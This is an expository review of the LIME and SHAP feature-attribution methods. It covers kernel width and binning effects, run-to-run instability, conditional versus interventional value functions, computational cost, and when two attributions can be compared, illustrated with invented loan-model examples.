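Published accounts of LIME's default kernel width for tabular data differ. For d features, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives 0.75d, while their other paper gives √(0.75d). LIME's code, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use lime*, uses 0.75√d, and the comments in a copy of the code on Hugging Face's *lime tabular* page give the same rule. With ten features, the three formulas give 7.5, 2.74 and 2.37, and the last is correct. The code also divides the squared distance by twice the squared width, whereas the original paper divides it by the squared width alone, so using the same width in both would define different neighbourhoods.

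With binning on, the distance between a copy and the original depends only on how many features are in a different bin. At the default width, a copy that differs in every feature still has e^(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, times the weight of an unaltered copy, however many features there are. With the loan model's three features, copies that differ in one, two and three of them have weights of 0.74, 0.55 and 0.41. This weighting favors nearby copies only slightly, so the default explanation for tabular data is "local" mainly in that it refers to the applicant's own bins.

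Garreau and von Luxburg considered LIME's wide default kernel satisfactory, because a very narrow kernel shrinks all the weights towards zero and the sign changes seemed to occur at small widths. But a user who takes "local" to mean "for applicants much like this one" will misread the result.

### What LIME recovers when the model is simple

A linear model's coefficients already show how it uses each feature, so we can check LIME's weights against them. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each LIME weight for a linear model is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. They also proved that, for any bounded model, a feature the model does not use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Both results support using LIME to catch a model relying on something it shouldn't.

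The proportion differs from feature to feature, however. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg tested a simplified version of tabular LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. Those eight correctly got weights of about zero. The other two got about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally steep in both. They concluded that users should not read too much into the size of a weight. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first kept its weight.

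The later paper shows that the default program does not have this particular fault, because the kernel width has no effect on the weights when the model is linear. The bins can still hide a feature. For a linear model, the weight equals the model's coefficient multiplied by

(average value in the input's own bin) − (average of the averages in the other bins)

LIME gives a feature of a linear model zero weight, whatever its coefficient, if the feature's average in the input's bin equals the mean of its averages in the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with evenly spread data and an input near the middle. With four bins, LIME gave clear weights to the features of a ten-feature linear model. With five, the input fell in the central bin, and all ten weights dropped to nearly zero. The same can happen with the default four bins if the data are skewed. Suppose the incomes in LIME's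 copies of an applicant average 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 in the four bins. If the applicant is in the third bin, the other three averages have a mean of 50,000, so income gets no weight in her explanation, even if the model depends on little else.

Under this formula, the sign of an income weight shows how the applicant's income range compares with the other ranges, not whether the prediction rises or falls as income rises. In a linear model where higher income always raises the prediction, an applicant in the lowest income bin gets a negative weight and one in the highest gets a positive weight.

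For models built from decision trees, LIME can also give a large weight to a feature that has no effect near the input. Suppose a model of two features predicts zero everywhere except for a bump in one corner. For an input far from the bump, both weights should ideally be close to zero, since the model is flat there. But if the input shares a bin with the bump on one feature, some of the copies in that bin land on the bump and raise the bin's average prediction, so the feature gets a large weight. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a regression tree. They expected the effect to be weaker with many features, because such alignments are then less common.

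### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same prediction returns somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel gives distant copies less weight. Later tests found that its robustness depends heavily on the number of copies, the input and the kernel width.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, explained why an image network had labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". They assumed a user would wait 20 seconds, enough for about 100 copies on their machine. Three runs highlighted noticeably different patches of the picture. They then repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was very low with fewer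 than about 200 copies but rose quickly as they added more.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew which features mattered. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and in each region three of eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region, and found that the top three features varied between runs. In several regions, LIME also tended to select the features that separated the regions over those that determined the label within the region. For one of these inputs, LIME recovered the three correct features when they drew the copies from a neighbourhood one-tenth as wide. Drawing more copies from the original neighbourhood would not have corrected the selection, because the explanation would still have described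 an area wider than the region.

LIME's results were more stable in other tests. For a model that imitated the COMPAS risk score, 50 runs consistently selected the same five features, including age, race and the number of prior offences. For one newsgroup message, all 100 runs picked the same three relevant words.

As the number of copies grows, the weights settle on fixed values that theory can predict. In simulations by Garreau and von Luxburg with 5,000 copies, the weights matched the predicted values for linear models with ten and twenty features. The proven guarantees are much weaker. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) notes that its guarantee is poor when there are many super-pixels or the kernel is narrow. In *GLIME* (2023), the number of copies proven to be enough for d features contains the factor 2^(4d), which exceeds a trillion for ten features. For text, the corresponding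 bound by Mardaoui and Garreau contains a factor of e^160 at the default width. Far fewer copies may be enough, so these bounds can't tell a user whether 5,000 is sufficient.

Weighting copies by distance makes an explanation more local but less stable. A narrow kernel leaves only a few copies with any real influence, which makes the LIME weights noisier. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found on a one-feature example that explanations became more stable as the kernel widened, but the surrogate imitated the model less closely. The original argument for robustness holds up reasonably well for small tables with the default settings, but not for images with a few hundred copies or for narrow neighbourhoods.

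### Attempts to make LIME stable

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) keeps the random copies but uses a statistical test, instead of a fixed default, to choose how many to generate for each prediction so that the explanation is stable. This can take a long time when the model is slow. It makes the answer repeatable for one neighbourhood but doesn't show that the neighbourhood is sensible. In the cubic example, unlimited sampling would always give −0.4 for a = 1 and +1.4 for a = 2.

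OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that meets a target R² set by the user, such as 0.9, because wider kernels give more stable explanations. Visani and colleagues tried it on a model of the risk of death, trained on medical records of 14,407 people. In the explanations, one extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old but only 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The two explanations used different kernel widths, which may account for some of the gap.

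The user still has to choose the target, and the search relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. Visani and colleagues observed this in their one-feature example, but it isn't true of the cubic. A target of 0.9 gives a neighbourhood of about −0.85 to 0.85 and a slope of −0.57. At a target of 0.8, two neighbourhoods match exactly, one from −0.94 to 0.94 and the other from −3.62 to 3.62. Their slopes are −0.47 and +6.87, so a rule that picks the wider one would reverse the explanation.

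BayLIME combines the copies with prior knowledge about which features matter, for instance from explanations of similar inputs. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal kernel weights, its estimate is

(λ · prior + αwn · LIME's estimate) / (λ + αwn)

where λ expresses confidence in the prior, n is the number of copies, w is the kernel weight of each copy and α reflects how closely the copies follow a straight line. The prior is the same in every run and does not depend on the kernel, so it steadies the result against both sources of variation. When Zhao and colleagues gave the program no informative prior, it was no more consistent than LIME. They also acknowledged that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

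In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) try to run the model less often. They use the theory of experimental design to find the points that estimate a line most precisely, then scatter the copies closely around those points. With only ten copies per explanation, their surrogates imitated the model better than LIME's did for almost all of the eleven inputs they tried on Visani and colleagues' one-feature example. They assume that the user already has a suitable kernel width, and took theirs from OptiLIME's search. They also warn that, with few copies or a small neighbourhood, a feature can count for the prediction in one run of LIME and against it in the next.

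### Limits that Ribeiro and colleagues stated themselves

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the copies and showing the result to the user, and the package returns an R² value with each explanation. A low R² is a good reason to distrust the weights, but a high one is less informative because it measures the fit over whatever neighbourhood the settings define. In the cubic example, the line with the wrong sign for small changes in x reaches an R² of 0.81 at a = 4.

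The on/off representation can also leave out what the model responds to. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. LIME would still return weighted patches, and neither more perturbed copies nor a better kernel width would make them identify the sepia tint.

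## What a SHAP value measures

A SHAP value is a feature's contribution to one prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features' values could become known. Calculating it requires a value function, v, which assigns each set S of features a number, v(S), to stand for the model's output when only those features' values are known. Researchers use several value functions, which can give different SHAP values for the same model and input.

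### Averaging over orderings

In the invented loan example, the model gave an applicant a 0.35 chance of repaying, against an average of 0.60. Suppose that the value function returns these figures for her, which are also invented:

| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.45 |
| Income | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.65 |
| Debt and income | 0.30 |
| Debt and age | 0.50 |
| Income and age | 0.60 |
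| All three | 0.35 |

Her debt lowers the value by 0.15 if it becomes known before her income, whether or not her age is known. If her income comes first, her debt lowers the value by 0.25, because a large debt reduces this model's output more when income is low. Debt comes before income in three of the six possible orders of the three features, so its average contribution is −0.20. The same calculation gives −0.10 for income and +0.05 for age, as in her SHAP list.

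No ordering contains a step of −0.20, although a waterfall plot would show one. She also can't conclude that her chance would have been 0.55 without the debt. The table gives 0.60 when only the debt is unknown, which is different from having no debt.

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Those features can come in |S|! orders and the ones after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, out of d! orders in total. With three features, the shares are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

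### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Lundberg and Lee justified this formula with three conditions: local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Shapley values are locally accurate because the steps in any ordering add up to the difference between the prediction and the value of v when no features are known. Missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in the message. It places no restriction on the scores in a table where every feature has a value.

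Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a mistake in the theorem that only Shapley values meet these conditions. Suppose a model multiplies three features, each nearly always 0 and occasionally 1, and we explain its prediction when all three are 1. Instead of averaging over orderings, we could always reveal the features in the same order. This method also meets the three conditions, but gives almost all the credit to the last feature, while Shapley's formula gives each feature about a third. The theorem needs a further condition, symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally to every set.

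*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) sets out the older version of the theorem. It combines local accuracy and symmetry with two other conditions: a player who never adds anything gets a score of zero, and when two games are added together, each player's scores are added too.

With symmetry included, the theorem is sound, but it applies to v, not to the model f. It proves that there is only one fair way to divide up the values in the table above, but does not determine where those values should come from. A feature can affect v even when changing it never changes f, so a feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution even though a useless player is guaranteed zero.

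### Three value functions

Suppose we know only that the applicant earns 24,000. There are three common ways to arrive at a value for the model's output.

| Value function | Definition | Meaning for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | The average prediction for people who earn 24,000, with the debts and ages such people have |
| Interventional | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | The average prediction if we enter an income of 24,000 for everyone and leave their debts and ages alone |
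| Baseline | v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) | The prediction for one reference applicant b whose income we change to 24,000 |

Here x is the person whose prediction we want to explain, X is a random person from the data, and E is an average. The conditional version measures what we can infer about the model's likely prediction from her values. The interventional version measures how the output changes when we set those inputs to her values. The baseline version compares her with one particular case.

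The conditional and interventional versions agree if the features are independent, because knowing her income then reveals nothing about her debt. In most real data, however, income and debt are related.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the versions can differ. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. We want to explain its prediction of 1 for the input (1, 1). Two features have two possible orderings, so the score of x₁ is the average of v(x₁) − v(none) and v(both) − v(x₂). The table adds two baselines to the original example.

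| Value function | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The interventional and conditional rows differ only in v(x₂). If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is 1 and that the model will predict 1, so the conditional value is 1. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand doesn't affect x₁, so the interventional value stays at 0.5. The values in every row follow from Shapley's formula and add up to the right total, so the uniqueness theorem is no reason to prefer one row over another.

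With the baseline (1, 1), both scores are zero because the input equals the baseline, even though the model depends entirely on x₁. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) showed that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the baseline scores over all the reference cases. Here half the reference cases are (0, 0), which gives scores of (1, 0), and half are (1, 1), which gives (0, 0), so the SHAP values are (0.5, 0).

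The choice of reference cases can change the scores a great deal. The same paper explains a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex had large scores. When he was compared with other older men, sex had no effect, age counted for less and physical activity for much more. Sundararajan and Najmi suggested using this flexibility to explain loan rejections. If the reference applicant is the same age as the rejected one, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the rejected applicant might be able to change.

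### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. But the conditional version is hard to estimate, so their general-purpose program, KernelSHAP, treats the features as independent and in effect computes the interventional version.

KernelSHAP also avoids going through every ordering. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets of known features, and thirty have over a billion. The program samples some of the sets, estimates v for each, and fits a linear surrogate with one coefficient per feature, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. KernelSHAP gives a set of known features the weight

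(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a set with one or nine known features a weight of 0.1, and a set with five a weight of about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the input, whereas KernelSHAP gives sets with almost nothing known as much weight as sets with almost everything known. The weights are infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the surrogate to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. When the surrogate is fitted to all the sets with these weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

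To estimate v for a set, the program keeps the applicant's values for the known features and copies the others from a row of the training data. It repeats this for many rows and averages the model's predictions. Because the copied values come from a single row each time, they keep their correlations with one another but not with the applicant's values.

Some programs draw every unknown feature separately, which breaks those correlations too. This can change the total that the scores must add up to. Sundararajan and Najmi gave the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are always either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average prediction is 0.5 on the real data but 0.25 if we draw the features separately. At (1, 1) the model predicts 1, so the scores add up to 0.5 with the real data and 0.75 with separate draws. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless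 rated the version with separate draws the clearest.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. In its original form, it follows the tree's branches for the known features. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Researchers have often called this form conditional, and it takes some account of correlations, but it uses only the information stored in the tree. A tree for the duplicated-feature example splits only on x₁, so TreeSHAP returns (0.5, 0), the interventional answer.

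*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared the versions on a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. TreeSHAP's results were close to the interventional ones, but with extra credit for the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features first. TreeSHAP also has an interventional mode, which *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports is the default in recent releases. A SHAP list that doesn't specify the version is therefore most likely interventional, but an older list for a tree model may not be.

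### The objection to conditional values

Janzing and colleagues argued that KernelSHAP's approximation should replace the definition it was meant to approximate. In their view, an explanation of a prediction should show how a program's inputs affect its output. The inputs cause that output, however debt, income and age affect one another in the world. To measure the effect of one input, we have to set it and leave the others alone. If we only observe it, our expectations about the other inputs change too, and their effects get mixed in. Setting some inputs and leaving the rest with their usual joint distribution gives the interventional value function.

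On this view, the conditional score of 0.25 for x₂ is a mistake, since changing x₂ never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi made the same objection and applied it to fairness. If a bank keeps a sensitive feature out of its model, conditional SHAP may still give that feature a large score, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Another test used a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Estimating the conditional averages was also a problem. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, the "average over patients with this blood pressure" is just the patient's own prediction. When this is true of every feature, whichever one comes first in an ordering gets all the credit, so all ten end up with equal scores. A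 tiny amount of random noise in the data was enough to produce this result. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids it, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

Conditional scores can even move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is f(x, y) = 100x + y, and the data contain equal numbers of the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of y is about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1), although raising y raises the prediction. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y = 0 reveals that x = 1 and raises the expected prediction.

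Frye and colleagues accept that conditional SHAP credits unused features, but they do not consider this a fault. They take a conditional score to measure how much the model's output depends on the information a feature carries, even if that information reaches the model through other features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues gave an example of when this might be useful. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model had no access to body mass index, but conditional SHAP gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with the other features. Conditional scores could similarly reveal that a lending model depends on a sensitive feature through substitutes for it, though Chen, Janizek and colleagues noted that a simple check of the correlations could reveal this too.

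The objection is right that a non-zero conditional SHAP score does not show that the model uses the feature, so the auditor in Sundararajan and Najmi's example would need other evidence.

### The objection to interventional values

Combining one person's known values with another person's values for everything else can produce impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. If we keep the first two values and take the third from another row, it will almost certainly not equal their product. The model was never trained on such inputs, so we have no reason to expect sensible predictions for them, but those predictions still affect the SHAP values.

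The problem is worse for images. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label a picture "dog" whenever it has many random black pixels. If the program blacks out unknown pixels, the explanation for a real photograph of a dog may mostly reflect how the classifier responds to black pixels.

Aas and colleagues made this objection with simulated data. They developed several ways to estimate conditional averages, including one that assumed the features followed a joint normal distribution and another that gave more weight to training examples that resembled the input on the known features. In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent. Once the correlation between them exceeded 0.05, all of their methods were more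 accurate than KernelSHAP.

"Accurate" here meant close to the true conditional SHAP values. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models and got the opposite result, but they measured error against the interventional answer, which is the model's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Both groups chose a standard that favoured their own side, so the tests can show only how well each program estimates its target, not which target is right.

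Frye and colleagues tried to avoid this with a task where they knew what made each case unusual. Each example had 20 features, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five highest scores. Even with very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two thirds were. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The values borrowed by interventional SHAP had created outliers, which changed the model's output for sets of features that should have looked normal.

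This is better evidence than the linear tests because the standard does not come from either formula. A defender of interventional SHAP could still reply that the five features explain why the case is an outlier in the data, but that the model might have detected it another way.

Frye and colleagues also objected that interventional SHAP can give different explanations for models that behave the same on real inputs. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its overall interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. Zero is a fair answer to whether the network uses the sex column, but a misleading one to whether the adjustment changed how it treats men and women. Someone could exploit this difference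 to hide a model's bias.

### Whether the purpose settles the choice

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP should depend on what the user wants to know, because interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data".

Their linear example shows the difference. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has an average of zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If the features are normally distributed with equal variances, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the scores for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5. Conditional SHAP divides the credit between features that carry the same information, even though the model gives them different coefficients.

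In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to represent the case where a user wants to understand the model. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting at the top of each list. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much this replacement changes the output before it is converted to a probability. The test does show that a rejected applicant should not use a conditional ranking to look for inputs that would change the bank's decision.

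"True to the Model or True to the Data?" describes an experiment for users who want to learn about the data. It used the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. When the model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes the model had ignored. Applying interventional SHAP to a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes gave similar results. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

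Kumar and colleagues were less optimistic and called the choice a "catch-22". Interventional SHAP depends on predictions for impossible inputs. Conditional SHAP requires a second model to describe how the features are related, and its scores depend on which features the analyst includes. In the duplicated-feature example, x₁ has a conditional score of 0.5 on its own. With one copy its score is 0.25, and with two copies each feature gets about 0.17, although the model and its predictions stay the same. If one of the copies is a sensitive feature, two auditors could report quite different scores for it because one left out a duplicate.

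One remedy is to use knowledge about which features cause which. An earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues averages only over orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies another gets an attribution of zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead counts a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features, and can separate the direct and indirect parts. Both methods require causal knowledge that a bank may not have.

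In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) tried to combine the interventional and conditional approaches. Blöbaum and Minorics had argued for interventional values in an earlier paper with Janzing, but here they accepted the objection that those values depend on impossible inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features by hand and then averages only over the resulting inputs that a separate classifier labels as realistic. It is less sensitive to correlations than conditional SHAP, and changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs does not affect it. But it can still credit features the model doesn't use. In the duplicated-feature example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic. Setting x₂ to 1 therefore leaves only (1, 1), and the scores are (0.25, 0.25), the same as for conditional SHAP.

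Chen and colleagues' distinction settles some cases. A rejected applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's model needs interventional or baseline scores, and a biologist looking for informative genes may prefer conditional ones. But scores that are "true to the model" also reflect its behaviour on applicants who could not exist. If the features are strongly correlated, neither version clearly shows how the model uses its inputs for realistic applicants only.

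### The cost of computing each version

Computation time is another reason to favour the interventional version. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied how the time needed to compute exact SHAP values grows with the size of the problem. For linear models, single decision trees and groups of trees that output a number, interventional and baseline values take polynomial time, which grows manageably. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard when the distribution is that of an actual dataset, so no known method computes them efficiently in every case. For neural networks, and for groups of trees that vote on a category, even baseline values are hard to compute. These results apply to exact values in the worst case, and programs such as KernelSHAP avoid the exact computation by approximating.

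Approximating SHAP values adds uncertainty, which lists of these values seldom show. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops methods for measuring this uncertainty, but only for interventional values, which the paper says the most common packages use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* addresses conditional values. It notes that shapr, the package that grew out of Aas and colleagues' work, offers many ways to estimate conditional values but no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

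Computing interventional scores requires running the model on altered inputs, so only the conditional approach is possible for people who have no access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions for them from a table of inputs and predictions, and these estimates have to be true to the data.

Because these choices affect the scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind the scores, which for SHAP include the value function and the reference data. For the loan applicant, one line would be enough, such as "interventional SHAP, compared with all applicants from the past year".

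### Additive models

Interventional SHAP has an exact and simple meaning for additive models, in which each feature i has its own curve fᵢ. When feature i becomes known, the interventional value function replaces the average height of its curve with the height at the actual value. The other terms stay the same, whatever is already known about them. The marginal contribution is therefore identical in every ordering, and the SHAP value is

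φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is its own component, fᵢ(xᵢ), minus that component's average over the data. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a single baseline input b is used instead of the data average, the SHAP value is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ).

The result holds however strongly the features are correlated. Impossible combinations do not distort the scores here, because the model evaluates each curve separately and each borrowed value came from a real person. A plot of one feature's scores for many people reproduces its curve, shifted up or down by a constant. For a classifier, all this applies to the sum before it is converted to a probability. Conditional SHAP lacks this property when features are correlated, as the model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 showed.

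The sign of a score shows only whether the applicant's component is above or below its average. As with LIME's weights, it does not show whether the curve rises or falls.

SHAP values lose this simple meaning when features interact. Kumar and colleagues considered a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the average prediction is zero, so the last feature to become known gets credit for the whole prediction. Each feature is last equally often, so they all get the same score, whatever their values. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1 and both features score 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. The conditional and interventional versions agree here, so switching between them would not help. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that, for some Boolean functions,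 exact Shapley values can credit an irrelevant feature and give zero to a relevant one.

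## When two attributions can be compared

In the invented loan example, the rejected applicant's debt scores −0.20 in SHAP and −0.12 in LIME. The SHAP score is debt's share of the gap between her prediction and the average, while the LIME score is the difference in predictions between two groups of altered copies of her application. Because the scores measure different quantities, the mismatch is not evidence that either is wrong.

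Sarpong and Commey generalize this in their survey of attribution methods. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model".

### What has to match

Two attributions can be compared only if they explain the same output. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. An analyst can run SHAP on either, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two features. In another invented lending model, the log-odds of repayment start at −1.5, rise by 1.5 if the applicant has a guarantor and fall by 10 if the applicant has a past bankruptcy. One in five past applicants had a bankruptcy and none had a guarantor. A new applicant has a guarantor and no bankruptcy, so her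 log-odds are 0 and her probability is 0.5.

| Output explained | No bankruptcy | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Probability | +0.07 | +0.29 |

These are exact interventional SHAP values. A bankruptcy lowers the log-odds by 10. A small part of that fall brings the probability practically to zero, so the rest barely changes it, but the whole fall counts on the log-odds scale.

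The features have to match too. Suppose a model multiplies three on/off features, and we explain its output of 1 when all three are on. Relative to a baseline where all are off, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If another analyst treats the last two as a single feature, the first one's score rises to 1/2, although the model is the same. The merged feature also scores 1/2, whereas the original scores of its two parts add up to 2/3. Scores for pixels, patches, words and whole sentences are therefore not directly comparable. Sarpong and Commey also want authors to report whether they rescaled the scores, clipped them or dropped their signs before plotting.

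Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). They use integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Shapley values with the same baselines give the same results.

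Both attributions must also use the same definition of an unknown or "off" feature. The value function sets this definition in SHAP. In LIME, the perturbation distribution sets it, including how the program bins numbers and how widely it samples. The path from the baseline to the input matters only for methods such as integrated gradients.

The survey's ten-item checklist covers all of these choices. It includes the model and output, the features, the baseline, the value function or perturbation distribution, and the path or sampling design. It also covers which mathematical guarantees hold and how large the approximation error is, with sample sizes and random seeds. The remaining items are a test of whether scrambling the model changes the scores, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes. A one-paragraph example entry for a credit-risk model lists the probability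 of default as the output, 14 features, 1,000 reference applicants and exact interventional TreeSHAP, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for attributions that already disagree. The analyst first confirms that both explain the same output with the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks. No standards body has adopted the checklist, and completing it lets a reader see where two studies differ but does not make them comparable.

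### A reversed ranking with no noise or error

SHAP and LIME can rank features in opposite orders even when the output, features, baseline and meaning of "off" all match. Consider the invented model

f = 0.3x₁ + x₂x₃x₄

at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), where "off" means 0. The model's output is 1.3. There are only 16 on/off patterns, so we can run the model on all of them and avoid sampling error.

In the Shapley calculation, x₁ always adds 0.3, so its score is 0.3. The feature x₂ adds 1 if x₃ and x₄ are already on, and nothing otherwise. It comes last of the three in a third of all orderings, so its score is 0.333. By symmetry, x₃ and x₄ also score 0.333, so all three rank above x₁.

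Now fit a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but count all 16 patterns equally. Each coefficient is then the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For x₁ this is again 0.3. For x₂ it is 0.25, because x₃ and x₄ are both on in a quarter of the patterns. The feature x₁ now ranks first. The full surrogate is

g = −0.25 + 0.3x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.25x₄

and it predicts 0.8 for the input, where the model gives 1.3. Like LIME's usual settings, this fit does not guarantee local accuracy. Its R² is 0.53, so a user who looked at the fit would have some warning.

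Weighting the patterns differently gives different scores. The table also includes a surrogate with LIME's default kernel for tabular data, and one that uses only the full input and the four patterns with a single feature off.

| How the patterns count | x₁ | x₂, x₃ and x₄ (each) | Surrogate's prediction for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| All 16 equally | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
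| LIME's default tabular kernel | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| At most one feature off | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

With the default kernel, x₁ drops back to last place by a hair, so the kernel width alone can decide the order. (This row assumes that the program draws all 16 patterns equally often and applies no ridge penalty.)

No row has the true ranking. When everything is on, switching off x₂ lowers the output by 1 and switching off x₁ lowers it by 0.3. When everything is off, switching on x₂ does nothing, while switching on x₁ adds 0.3. Each score in the table averages over situations like these, but with different weights. Game theorists call the equal-weight scores Banzhaf values, which Sarpong and Commey list as an alternative to Shapley values.

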